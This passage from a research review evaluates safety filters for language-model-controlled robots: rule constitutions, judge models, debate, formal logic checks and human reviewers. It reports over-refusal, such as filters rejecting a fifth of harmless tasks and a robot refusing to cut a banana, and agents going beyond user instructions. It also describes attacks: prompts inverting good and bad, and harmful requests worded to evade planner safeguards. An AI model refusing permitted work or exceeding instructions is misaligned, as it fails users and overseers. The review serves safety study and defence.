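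Sermanet and colleagues also gave a model reports of injuries treated in US hospitals and had it write scenarios from the injured person's point of view. Such reports can supply rules as well as test questions, but in the published experiments they generated all the constitutions from the images and tested them on the injury scenarios. Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers matched human judgments 94.7% of the time with the best constitution and 89.7% with no constitution. This suggests that rules learned from one kind of accident can help with another.

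A program next assembles the rules into a constitution. The most successful method goes through a long list and adds only rules that the constitution does not already cover and that create no ethical conflict. A language model can then amend each rule by generating a situation in which the rule gives the wrong result and rewriting the rule to handle it. For example, Asimov's first law might stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, because surgery injures the patient. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm instead. The process repeats until the model finds no further exception or reaches a set number of rounds.

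Amending a constitution does not always improve it. Five rounds of amendment raised the overall score of one generated constitution from 68.7% to 80.6%, but ten rounds lowered the score of Asimov's three laws from 75.1% to 67.7%.

The project's headline result is an alignment rate of 84.3%, the share of test questions on which the model's verdict matched the human one, averaged over two conditions. In normal use, the model with the best constitution matched people 87.7% of the time. It matched them 80.9% of the time when the prompt told it to treat good as bad and bad as good but still to obey its constitution, which imitates a model that an attacker has compromised.

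Without a constitution, the model scored 83.6% in normal use and 33.6% in the attack condition. The constitution added about 4 percentage points in normal use and 47 under attack. Even the 4-point gain is uncertain, because the model without a constitution was asked a vaguer question (whether an instruction was undesirable, not whether it broke a rule). This constitution was also the best of 339 compared on the same benchmark, and the highest of many scores tends to be partly luck.

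The best constitution is nearly 300,000 characters long, which is too long for most people to review properly and slow for a model to read before each decision. A 929-character constitution scored 88.8% in normal use but 61.3% under attack. Long, specific rules seem to matter most when the developer cannot trust the model's judgment.

The alignment rate counts misses and false rejections together, so it does not show what share of dangerous instructions a filter would miss. A developer needs the two rates separately. Suppose that half of the instructions in a test are undesirable and a filter's accuracy is 87.7%. Its recall could be anywhere from about 75%, if all its errors were misses, to 100%, if they were all false rejections.

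One false rejection occurred in a live trial with a video camera, when the model refused to let someone cut a banana because a rule protected fragile items. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that interpreting rules requires common sense, so a constitution cannot fully make up for a model that lacks it.

These experiments used Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo, and newer models would probably score higher. However, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, a harder set of questions that adds videos and tests of operating limits, such as limits on force or reach. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, models did better with text than with video on this benchmark, and none reasoned adequately about the limits of a particular robot body.

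### A second model as judge

A second model can judge the planner's output without completing the task itself. In a small test by Sermanet and colleagues, a separate model reviewed dangerous commands that an attacker had obtained from a self-driving system. With suitable prompts, it rejected the commands in all seven situations, even without a constitution. Seven cases are too few to rule out a recall well below 100%, but they show that a second model can stop commands from a compromised planner.

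A judge that reads only the instruction has little information. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (Karne and Balaji, 2026) tested guard models built to screen chat messages on ordinary kitchen tasks requested for harmful reasons. The guards flagged nearly all requests that stated the harm bluntly but few that only implied it, although human readers recognised the intent in most cases. Making the guards stricter reduced misses but caused more false alarms. Showing the judge the scene may not help with such requests, because the scene often doesn't reveal the reason for a task.

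For hazards that do depend on the scene, *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models judge single actions given a complete written description of the surroundings. The test contains 500 safe and 500 unsafe actions. Many differ only in a detail, such as whether a stove burner is hot when the robot wipes it. The last two columns of the table apply the measured rates to a hypothetical workload of 1,000 actions, 100 of them unsafe.

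| Model | Unsafe actions rejected | Safe actions rejected | Unsafe actions accepted per 1,000 | Safe actions rejected per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 22.7% | 1 | 204 |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.4% | 16.0% | 3 | 144 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.4% | 21.4% | 4 | 193 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8% | 6.6% | 8 | 59 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 10.4% | 22 | 94 |

Choosing Gemini 3 Pro over Qwen3-32B would prevent about 7 more unsafe actions per 1,000 but cause 145 more false rejections, or about 20 for each additional unsafe action prevented. That may be worthwhile if the action could start a fire, but not if it could only break a cup. However, the models' recall did not rise steadily with the severity of the hazard. Several did worse on the second-highest of four severity levels, which includes running a microwave with a sponge inside, than they did overall.

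False rejections also accumulate when a filter judges every action separately. The household tasks in CAPSafe take about 21 steps on average. If a filter wrongly rejected 6.6% of safe actions and its errors were independent, only about 24% of entirely safe 21-step plans would run without interruption. The real figure should be higher, because the safe actions in the test closely resemble dangerous ones and most steps in a household plan do not. Still, even a low rate of false rejections per action can make a robot very slow to finish a job.

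A model that judges single actions accurately may still write unsafe plans. Farag and colleagues also had the models write complete plans for 243 household tasks in scenes with about 12 potential hazards each. With a basic prompt, Gemini 3 Pro produced a safe and successful plan for 36% of tasks. Examples of safe plans, written safety guidelines and an instruction to review its own plan raised this to 78%. Qwen3-32B, the most accurate judge of single actions, reached only 31%.

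Some of these plans were dangerous because they left out a step, such as switching off the stove after cooking. In 62% of the tasks that Gemini 3 Pro finished unsafely, the problem was a hazard left at the end. A filter that checks only individual actions cannot catch such a hazard when every action in the plan is safe. It also has to check the state of the room after the last step.

Farag and colleagues gave the models a perfect written description of each scene, including whether food had expired and what a plate was made of. A real robot would have to work out these details from its cameras. The same models would therefore probably catch less in a real kitchen than they did in the study, although newer models may do better.

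### Several models in debate

Telling a planner to think about safety can make it refuse safe instructions. When Wang and colleagues added such a prompt to a single model, it rejected 85% of unsafe instructions but also up to 40% of safe ones, and it completed only 32% of safe tasks.

MADRA, their alternative, has several models separately assess the instruction and give reasons. A critic model scores each argument for logic, coverage of risks, use of evidence and clarity. For example, it should give a lower score to an argument against using an appliance that relies on a broken wire nobody has mentioned. The debating models then receive the scores and one another's arguments and revise their answers. The debate stops when their answers agree. If they don't agree by the end of the last round, the majority answer is used.

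In the main comparison, the system with debate rejected 92% of unsafe instructions and completed 73% of safe tasks. Debate helped most by reducing false rejections. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the safety prompt and the debate both rejected 90.7% of unsafe instructions, but the debate reduced false rejections from 33.6% to 7.9%. Across eight models, debate still rejected 8% to 28% of safe instructions. The safe instructions in Wang and colleagues' benchmark were designed to resemble unsafe ones, such as microwaving a ceramic bowl instead of a metal one, so a household robot might reject fewer safe instructions in everyday use.

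Wang and colleagues' results still show a trade-off between safety and usefulness, although they write that debate breaks it. In one set of tests on SafeAgentBench, they kept the debating models the same and replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o as the critic. The rejection rate rose from 90.6% to 96.6% for unsafe instructions and from 11.6% to 29.3% for safe ones. Debate improved on the plain safety prompt, but developers still had to choose how cautious to make it.

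Debate also cannot supply knowledge that all the models lack. Their initial answers agreed in 62% of cases. Early agreement ends the debate, so if every model has overlooked the same hazard, it stays undetected. The assessment takes about 10 to 15 seconds, which is acceptable before a household task but too slow for checks during fast motion.

### What fewer misses cost

The AutoRT team's claim that some unsafe tasks will get through still holds. The best recent checks miss a much smaller share than AutoRT's filter did, at least when the model has the relevant information and a direct question to answer. But no model has reliably caught every unsafe task, and even Zhu and colleagues' three gates did not prevent all harm.

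Checks with high recall have often refused about a fifth of harmless requests. Gemini 3 Pro did so when it judged single actions, and the two GPT models left a fifth or more of harmless closed-loop tasks undone in SayDo. But the GPT models completed nearly all the harmless kitchen tasks, and GPT-6 Astra made no false rejections in Grover's small test. The rate of false refusals seems to depend heavily on how closely the robot's everyday work resembles the hazards it should avoid, so a laboratory robot may refuse far more harmless requests than an equally cautious robot that tidies a living room.

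False rejections can also create work for people. If a robot receives 100 harmless requests a day and refuses 20 of them, someone has to review those refusals or leave the tasks undone. A stricter filter could therefore give people more refusals to review, even as it reduces the number of dangerous plans they need to catch.

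## Checking plans against formal rules

A model-based check can accept a hazard that it rejected under different wording. The main automated alternative is to write the safety rule in logic and have a program test whether the plan ever breaks it. The program gives the same result for the same plan and rule, and the test doesn't require information about why an oven is dangerous. But someone or something has to write the rule first, and existing systems differ mainly in how they produce the rule.

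### One rule and two plans

Most of these systems use linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about what happens over a sequence of steps. Its simplest statements are true or false at each step, such as "the oven is on". The symbols ! (not), & (and) and → (if ... then) combine these statements, and four operators describe when they are true.

| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
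| G | At every step | G !on: the oven is never on |
| F | Now or at some later step | F closed: the door is closed at some point |
| X | At the next step | X closed: the door is closed at the next step |
| U | Until | !black U orange: the robot stays out of the black room until it has visited the orange one |

Take the rule that the oven is never on with its door open. The statements "on" and "open" must never be true together, so the formula is

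G !(on & open)

A language model can often translate an English rule into formal logic after seeing a few examples. For instance, the prompt in *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023), by Yang, Raman and colleagues, pairs "don't turn on A" with G !is_switchedon(A).

Suppose a robot is standing at the oven with a dish in its gripper. The oven is off and its door is closed. Two plans contain the same four actions in a different order, and the program works out the state of the oven after each action.

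| Step | Plan A | Oven after this step | Plan B | Oven after this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the oven | Open, off | Open the oven | Open, off |
| 2 | Put the dish in | Open, off | Switch the oven on | **Open, on** |
| 3 | Close the oven | Closed, off | Put the dish in | Not checked |
| 4 | Switch the oven on | Closed, on | Close the oven | Not checked |

Plan A passes because the oven is never open and on at the same time. Plan B breaks the rule at step 2, so the program rejects it before the robot moves. No action in plan B is dangerous in itself, so a filter that checked each action without tracking whether the oven was open or on would not reject the plan.

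For longer formulas, the program first builds an automaton, a diagram of possible situations and the events that lead from one to another. The oven rule needs only two situations, "kept so far" and "broken", with no way back from the second. Other rules can be temporarily unmet and satisfied later in the plan. For example, Yang and colleagues require a robot to close the fridge if it has ever opened it. A plan breaks this rule only if it ends with the fridge still open. Their program therefore lets a plan continue as long as some later action could still satisfy every rule, and checks the rules again when the plan stops.

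Checking a plan against formal rules can catch hazards that remain after the plan ends, which judges that assess one action at a time miss. Plan A, for example, switches the oven on and never switches it off, so it would fail the formula G (on → F !on), which requires that whenever the oven is on, it is eventually switched off.

### Where the rules come from

In Yang and colleagues' Safety Chip system, a person states each rule in English, GPT-4 translates it into linear temporal logic (LTL), and an LTL expert checks the translation. If the planner proposes an action that would break a rule, the system blocks it and a language model explains the violation so that the planner can try something else.

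Yang and colleagues tested this in a simulated home, with between one and five rules at a time. Some tests involved only moving between four rooms, while others involved household tasks such as putting salmon in the fridge.

| Version | Runs that broke no rule, moving between rooms | Runs that broke no rule, household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Planner without the rules | 38% | 30% |
| Rules in the planner's prompt | 56% | 56% |
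| Formal check, translations not reviewed | 84% | 94% |
| Formal check, translations reviewed by experts | 100% | 100% |

The 100% is less impressive than it looks because the simulator gave the program the exact state of every object, so a correct formula could hardly fail. The difference between the last two rows is more informative, because it shows how much harm mistranslations did. Mistranslations also reduced the share of tasks the robot completed, which was 76% and 88% in the two sets of tests with unreviewed formulas and 98% in both after the experts' review.

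The advantage of a formal check grew with the number of rules. In tests with up to ten rules, a real Spot robot using the Safety Chip broke none. A planner with the same rules in its prompt followed all of them in 34% of runs, but never when there were more than five.

Experts in temporal logic are scarce, so *SELP*, by Wu, Xiong and colleagues, replaces the expert's review with a vote. A language model paraphrases the user's command 20 times and translates each paraphrase into ten formulas. A program groups the formulas that are logically equivalent and picks the largest group. For example, if the command is "If you visit A, then in the next step you should visit B", a careless translation might only require the robot to visit B at some point after A. The program rejects that translation if most of the others require B in the next step. The planner then writes its plan one action at a time,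 and the program sets to zero the probability of any action that would make the chosen formula impossible to satisfy.

Voting among many fairly reliable translations works well if their errors are independent. If each of 200 translations had an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. But these translations are not independent, because one model paraphrases a single sentence. If the model gets "unless" wrong once, it may make the same mistake in most of the 200.

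Wu and colleagues report that SELP improved the safety rate by 10.8% over the best existing planner in drone navigation and by 20.4% in moving objects on a table. "Safe" here means that the plan followed the user's command, so a plan that follows a dangerous command counts as safe.

RoboGuard has a language model write rules for hazards that the user did not mention. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) give the model general rules, such as "do not physically harm anyone", and the robot's map of objects and places, but not the user's request. The model turns each rule into a formula specific to the scene, and a program checks the plan against all the formulas. The formulas can change during a task. In one trial, a user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people at first, so no rule applied. When the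 robot detected someone and added them to the map, the model wrote a rule against approaching that person, and the program stopped the plan.

The main test of RoboGuard used 70 harmful requests (seven kinds of harm, each worded ten ways) in three simulated settings. The requests were deliberately worded to get past the planner's own safeguards, so the results may not apply to a planner's ordinary mistakes. RoboGuard reduced the share of harmful requests that led to an unsafe plan from 92.3% to 2.3%, and it accepted all ten safe tasks. On a real wheeled robot, it stopped all 35 harmful requests.

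Ravichandran and colleagues also tested how much the quality of the formulas matters. In a simulated office building, 4.3% of the harmful requests succeeded when the model reasoned about each rule before writing a formula, and 12.8% succeeded when it wrote the formulas straight away. The same program checked the plans in both cases, so the increase came from worse formulas. In one example, the formulas written without reasoning left a person unprotected and banned the robot from a doorway that it only had to avoid blocking.

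SafePlan, by Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2025), has a model write from scratch the conditions that must hold before and after each task. Before the robot picks up a cup, for example, it must be next to the cup and have an empty gripper, and afterwards it must be holding the cup. A model then compares the robot's program with these conditions. This takes less work than a full formal check, but it doesn't prove that the program meets the conditions, because a model makes the comparison.

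SafePlan's best-known figures come from a different part of the system, in which a model screens requests before any planning. Of 621 requests, this screen accepted 6% to 8% of the unsafe ones and 57% to 71% of the safe ones, depending on the model. It did worse on tasks that involved caring for people, accepting 29% of the unsafe requests with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Obi and colleagues tested the written conditions on only 18 simulated tasks, chosen because they tend to cause errors such as looking for an object that isn't there. The success rate rose from 22% to between 84% and 95%, but blocking faulty code counted as a success, so the test is better evidence about broken programs than about dangerous ones.

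The same researchers then built SafeGate, presented in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026). A language model lists the hazards of a request, first from the task alone, then from the surroundings and finally from what is known about the user. SafeGate matches each hazard to a template in a library written by people who drew on a safety standard for personal care robots. Each template contains formal conditions with blanks for the objects involved. If a serious hazard cannot be prevented, SafeGate rejects the request. If important information is missing, such as the contents of a bottle the robot should bring from the fridge, it prompts the user for it. If a hazard has no template, it prompts the user to write one. For accepted requests, a program simulates the plan step by step and checks every condition before the robot moves.

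In a benchmark of 230 tasks, SafeGate accepted 92.8% of the safe tasks and none of the 100 unsafe ones. By the rule of three, its true miss rate on such unsafe tasks could still be as high as 3%. GPT-4o alone also accepted none of the unsafe tasks, but it accepted only 52% of the safe ones. The benchmark covered only the stages before planning, so SafeGate's higher acceptance of safe tasks did not depend on its formal plan check. When tasks were ambiguous, SafeGate asked the user in only 28% of cases, compared with 91% for GPT-4o, although GPT-4o also asked about nearly half of the safe tasks.

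### What the proof covers

A formal check proves that a plan obeys the written rule. As Ravichandran and colleagues put it, the plan is safe "as determined by the safety specifications". A plan can pass the check and still cause harm, for several reasons.

The rule needed to catch a mistake may be missing. If the dish in plan A is a plastic chopping board, the plan still passes, because the only rule is about the door. The program will keep approving it until someone adds a rule about what can go in an oven.

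A rule may also differ slightly from what its writer meant. RoboGuard's model outputs the formula G (goto(doorway_1) → F !goto(doorway_1)) with the explanation that if the robot goes to a doorway, it must leave immediately. But F means "now or at some later step", so the formula doesn't require the robot to leave at once. It may not even require the robot to leave. RoboGuard's basic statements describe the robot's actions instead of the state of the room, so a plan to go to the doorway and then inspect a box from there seems to satisfy the formula while the robot is still in the way. Ravichandran and colleagues present this formula as an example of what the model gets right when it reasons first.

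Some hazards are hard to express as formal rules. The Safety Chip's vocabulary has seven basic statements, such as that an object is open, switched on or inside another. None describes what a bottle contains or the arm's path. When GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip, the plan would have passed any rule in this vocabulary that allowed the robot to put the cup in the basket. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that LTL may be unsuitable where continuous motion matters for safety.

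The program that checks the plan also needs accurate information about the state of the room. If the robot's camera mistakes an open oven door for a closed one, the program will apply its rules correctly, but to the wrong situation. Yang and colleagues assume perfect information about the state of objects and the effects of actions, and Ravichandran and colleagues list the need for an accurate, up-to-date map as a main limitation.

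The first two problems limit recall. Even with perfect information about the room, recall is about c × t, where c is the share of unsafe plans that break a rule someone intended to write, and t is the share of those plans for which the formula is correct. If the rules cover 90% of unsafe plans and the formulas are right for 95% of those, recall is 85.5%. Better translation could raise it to 90% at most, and only new rules could raise it further.

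### Wrong rules in RoboGuard

In *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when formulas are wrong. They compared RoboGuard, SafePlan and their own system, RuleGraph, on two sets of instructions. The first set had 70 harmful instructions based on RoboGuard's own test. The second had 97 long instructions, most of which combined harmless tasks with a harmful one. RoboGuard let through about 6% of the first set and 9% of the second, and every harmful plan it let through could be traced to an incorrect formula.

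One instruction was to put an oven mitt on the counter and leave the oven on with its door open. RoboGuard's model wrote the rule G !switchoff(oven), which forbids the robot to switch the oven *off*, and the plan passed because it obeyed this rule. Another instruction was to take a carbon monoxide detector off its outlet and put it on a closet shelf. The model banned switching the detector off but not removing it, and another formula it wrote required the detector to end up on the shelf. In RoboGuard's original design, the model that writes the rules does not receive the user's request, so it is unclear how the user's goal got into them. Taheri and colleagues may have set up the system differently.

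RoboGuard's results vary enormously between tests.

| Test | Share of harmful requests that RoboGuard let through |
|---|---|
| RoboGuard's own simulated test | 2.3% |
| RuleGraph's test, 70 harmful instructions | 5.7% |
| RuleGraph's test, 97 long instructions | 9.3% |
| SafeGate's benchmark, 100 unsafe tasks | 39% |
| SafeGate's simulator, 30 hazardous tasks | 93% |

The developers of rival systems ran the last four tests and may not have set up RoboGuard as carefully as its own developers would have. But the pattern also fits the limit on recall. RoboGuard's own test used harms that its general rules clearly cover, such as colliding with a person. SafeGate's simulated tasks included hazards from missing information or from the state in which the robot leaves a room, which RoboGuard's rules barely covered. A developer who relied on the 2.3% figure could badly underestimate how many unsafe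 plans would get through in a home.

RuleGraph uses plain-language rules instead of temporal logic. A language model turns six general principles into rules for the scene, such as "never touch a person while holding a knife". It also splits the instruction into parts and removes the harmful ones. The planner then writes a separate plan for each relevant rule, and a model judges whether each plan obeys its rule. The system merges the plans in stages, and the result is judged again at each stage. A conventional program checks only whether the actions are physically possible. RuleGraph is therefore closer to the model-based filters than to the Safety Chip, and it doesn't prove that its plans obey the rules.

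RuleGraph's results are still good. Taheri and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0% on both sets, meaning that no final plan contained the harmful outcome. RuleGraph handled 98.57% of the first set and 83.51% of the second correctly. The first figure means only that it refused 69 of 70 entirely harmful instructions. The second is more informative, because for most of the 97 long instructions the robot had to complete the harmless part and leave out the rest. RoboGuard managed this for 16% of them and SafePlan for 20%. RuleGraph also completed all 40 instructions in a separate, safe set.

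RuleGraph's developers wrote these 97 instructions themselves. By the rule of three, the true failure rate on similar instructions could still be as high as 3.1%. The 70 shorter instructions add little evidence because they derive from only seven kinds of harm, and zero failures in seven independent trials would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 35%.

RuleGraph had no failures on the long instructions, while RoboGuard had 9 and SafePlan had 5. Its lead over RoboGuard is unlikely to be luck, but its lead over SafePlan is less certain, because a gap that large would appear about 6% of the time if the two were equally good. Still, repeated checks seem to help. When Taheri and colleagues gave all the rules to a single planning stage, 2 of the 97 harmful outcomes got through and the share of instructions handled correctly fell to 67%.

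### Reviewing rules instead of plans

Formal checks could save people a lot of work. Someone who approves 100 plans a day reads 36,500 a year, while ten rules need one careful review and another whenever something relevant changes. Yang and colleagues cite research showing that even experts find it easier to check a formula than to write one, which suggests that a model should write the first draft.

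A mistake in a rule is also easier to fix permanently than a lapse of attention. Once someone corrects the formula about the oven, the program will enforce the correct version on every plan and every robot that uses it. Until then, every robot repeats the same mistake, whereas a person who overlooks an open oven door once may notice it the next time.

How much of this saving a developer gets depends on whether anyone actually reviews the formulas.

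| System | Who or what writes the formal conditions | Does a person check them before use? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Chip | A language model, from a person's rule | Yes, an expert |
| SELP | A language model, by vote | No |
| RoboGuard | A language model, for each scene | No |
| SafePlan | A language model, for each task | No |
| SafeGate | People, as templates | Yes, but not how a template is applied |

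RoboGuard writes new formulas whenever the map changes, so it can respond to a new person or object. But nobody can review those formulas in advance, and reviewing them as they appear could take as long as reviewing the plans. An expert has checked every formula in the Safety Chip's list, but the list doesn't cover objects that nobody anticipated.

Templates are a promising compromise. A person can review "never put X in the oven" once, and the system then only has to identify which objects count as X. It can still make mistakes, such as missing a plastic board, but it can no longer confuse "on" with "off" in the rule itself.

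The harder problem with templates is deciding who should add new ones. SafeGate relies on the user, who may know that a relative is allergic to nuts but is unlikely to know how to write a formal condition. In trials with a real robot, Obi and colleagues found that the system prompted for new templates when it met an unfamiliar hazard, but they did not measure the quality of the templates that users wrote. A user in a hurry could write one that stops the warning without removing the danger.

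Developers can also use reviewed rules to train the planner. In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote safety rules for four simple planning problems, including one where a ferry must never be overloaded. They trained a language model on plans that a program had checked against these rules, then rewarded it for writing plans that passed. This should reduce the share of unsafe plans that reach the filter. But if the planner is trained on the same rules the filter uses, both will miss hazards that those rules omit.

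Someone therefore still has to find the missing rules, which is hard to do by reading the existing ones. An expert could confirm that G !(on & open) is translated perfectly without noticing that no rule keeps plastic out of the oven. A person who reads the plan "put the chopping board in the oven, close the oven, switch the oven on" has a better chance of noticing the problem, if they are still paying attention after reading hundreds of harmless plans.

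## What a human reviewer catches and misses

Most people would stop a robot from putting a plastic chopping board in the oven, even without a rule about plastic. They also have information about their own home or workplace that a filter lacks, such as which of two identical bottles holds cleaning fluid. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a study of software agents that operate a computer for someone, lists context, preferences and expertise among the things human supervision adds. It also cites several systems in which an agent performed better with a person than alone.

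The person who gave an instruction also knows what they meant by it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model-based filter for Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. The filter accepted 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. A household robot told to clear the table could similarly treat the instruction as consent to clear away a half-finished jigsaw puzzle.

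People may also make different mistakes from a model. If so, even a fairly careless reviewer would add some protection, because the bad plans they missed would mostly be ones the filter had already rejected.

### Do people catch what filters miss?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the company's filter with 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code in a coding study. Claude Code asked the testers for permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The filter judged the same commands. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Anthropic published how many commands each side rejected and how many only one side rejected, and the other numbers in the table are calculated from these.

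| | Filter rejected | Filter accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the filter caught 89%. They caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the filter accepted, or 5%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the filter's, they would have caught about 16, and a shortfall this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Commands that were hard for the filter to recognise as dangerous therefore seem to have been hard for people too. Adding the testers behind the filter would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

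Anthropic sells the product that did better in the experiment. The experiment also removed much of what makes people useful as reviewers, because the testers worked in an artificial environment where they had no special knowledge and nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic's 52 real cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, which suggests that people do better with their own work. Anthropic calls the filter "arguably a regression" for users who review every action carefully, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

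Careful review is hard because a reviewer has to notice that something may be wrong, understand what the plan would do, decide to refuse it and, if the robot is already moving, act in time.

### Noticing a rare hazard

In 1948, Norman Mackworth began the laboratory study of how well people keep watch over long periods. In the best-known version of his task, people watch a pointer move around a clock-like dial and report the occasional double step. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, write that Mackworth found a clear decline in performance after the first half hour. According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, the decline typically occurs within 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15.

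When people detect fewer signals, they may have become worse at telling a signal from the background, more reluctant to report one, or less likely to be looking at all. Klein and Feltmate describe a disagreement about this that goes back to the early 1960s. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call this decline in detection one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology but treat its cause as an open question. The cause matters for the design of a reviewer's job because telling reviewers that false rejections are acceptable could make them less reluctant to reject a plan, but would not help someone who had stopped reading the plans.

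People also miss more hazards when hazards are rare, even at the start of a shift. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools among other objects in cluttered images. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later studies that found the same effect with driving hazards, baggage images and medical scans. Experts show the effect too. In an experiment by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, reported in *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, specialists read the same cancer cases twice, once among their ordinary clinical work and once in a set where cancer was common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item.

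| Search | Missed when more common | Missed when rare |
|---|---|---|
| Tools in cluttered images | 7% (in half of the images) | 30% (in 1% of the images) |
| Cancers in mammograms | 12% | 30% (clinical work) |
| Illegal items in the game | 8% (items that appeared more than 1% of the time) | 73% (items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time) |

The game suggests that the frequency of each kind of hazard matters, as well as the total. In the invented example from the first section, 2.4% of the plans the filter accepted were unsafe. If those plans were spread evenly over twenty kinds of hazard, a reviewer would meet each kind about once in 800 plans, which is rarer than the items players usually missed. But reading a plan is different from searching a picture, so the game's exact percentages may not apply to plan review.

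A better filter makes unsafe plans rarer, so the reviewer who checks the remaining plans probably misses a larger share of the unsafe ones, but fewer get past both the filter and the reviewer. At the miss rates that Wolfe and colleagues found, a reviewer checking 1,000 plans would overlook 35 unsafe plans if 500 were unsafe (7%) and 3 if 10 were unsafe (30%). A developer who tested the reviewer on a set in which half the plans were unsafe would therefore greatly overestimate how much the reviewer adds to a good filter.

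Trust in the automation is another problem. The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed research on automation complacency in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Drawing on Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), it describes complacency as paying too little attention to an automated system and its output, usually because the system rarely fails. Researchers have observed it in air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial plants. They found less of it in simple tasks and more when the automation was reliable.

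Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises her argument that automating routine work turns people into supervisors but takes away the experience they need to step in when the automation fails. They are left with the part of the job they do worst, which is waiting for a rare failure and then handling it out of practice. A laboratory technician who spends a year approving a robot's plans may lose the familiarity with reagents that made them a good reviewer. One programmer told Dissanayake and colleagues that their coding skills were "getting rusty" because they now generated everything with AI.

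### Keeping reviewers alert

Breaks are the simplest remedy. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call, or telling people how well they were doing could reduce or eliminate the decline, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline.

But short shifts can only restore a reviewer's initial performance. In Anthropic's experiment, testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so perfectly timed breaks might have kept the rate at about 17%.

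The evidence on adding a second reviewer is mixed. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites an experiment with simulated mammograms in which pairs of people missed significantly fewer targets than people working alone. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite another in which a second searcher did not help with the tendency to miss rare targets. Dividing the work by type of target has also reduced misses, so one reviewer might check robot plans for heat and fire while another checks for chemicals.

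Making people wait before they answered did not solve the problem of misses, and neither did showing them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. There is therefore little evidence that a countdown before a reviewer can click "approve" would help. But letting people correct their previous answer did reduce misses in one study, because some people had responded too fast. A robot could wait a few seconds after approval so that the reviewer can change their mind.

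Becker and colleagues tested a more promising method, planting targets. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among shapes resembling an L, and a T was present in 10% of the 250 real searches. The students found more of the Ts in the real searches when they were also given 50 extra searches and told afterwards whether a T had been there. The extra searches worked equally well in a block or scattered among the real ones, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. A later experiment suggested that the method works mainly by making targets seem more common, and that the feedback matters less.

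Many countries require airport software that adds a fictitious gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners learn immediately whether the threat they spotted was planted, and those who fall below a monthly standard have to retrain. A company could likewise mix dangerous plans into a reviewer's queue and block them from ever reaching a robot. It would then also know roughly what share of dangerous plans each reviewer catches, which AutoRT's records could not show. For a reviewer who rejected 40 of 50 planted plans, the 95% confidence interval for that share would be about 67% to 89%.

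The planted plans would have to be frequent. In Becker and colleagues' scattered version, one search in six was planted, which raised the share of searches containing a target from 10% to 25%. Dissanayake and colleagues saw a single reminder wear off quickly when they asked people to check code written by an agent. Participants corrected 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had ended in a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

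A more serious limitation is that planted targets mainly help people find similar ones. When Becker and colleagues had students search for the letters T and O, the improvement for each letter depended on how often it appeared among the planted searches. Developers can plant only hazards they have already thought of, and they could often write a rule against those instead. Planting would help least with hazards nobody has thought of, which are the main reason to have a human reviewer.

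Changing the question may help reviewers catch rare hazards. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people pointed out the item most like the target instead of saying whether a target was present. They no longer missed targets more often when targets were rare. A reviewer could similarly mark the step in each plan most likely to cause harm, without having a particular hazard in mind. But when other researchers also asked whether the chosen item really was a target, the effect of rarity returned. It might therefore be more useful to pass the marked step to a separate check than to ask the same reviewer whether it is really hazardous.

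### Understanding what the plan would do

No published study appears to have measured how often people detect dangerous robot plans written by a language model. AutoRT's teleoperators rejected all 14 tasks that the filter had wrongly let through, but those included impossible tasks as well as dangerous ones.

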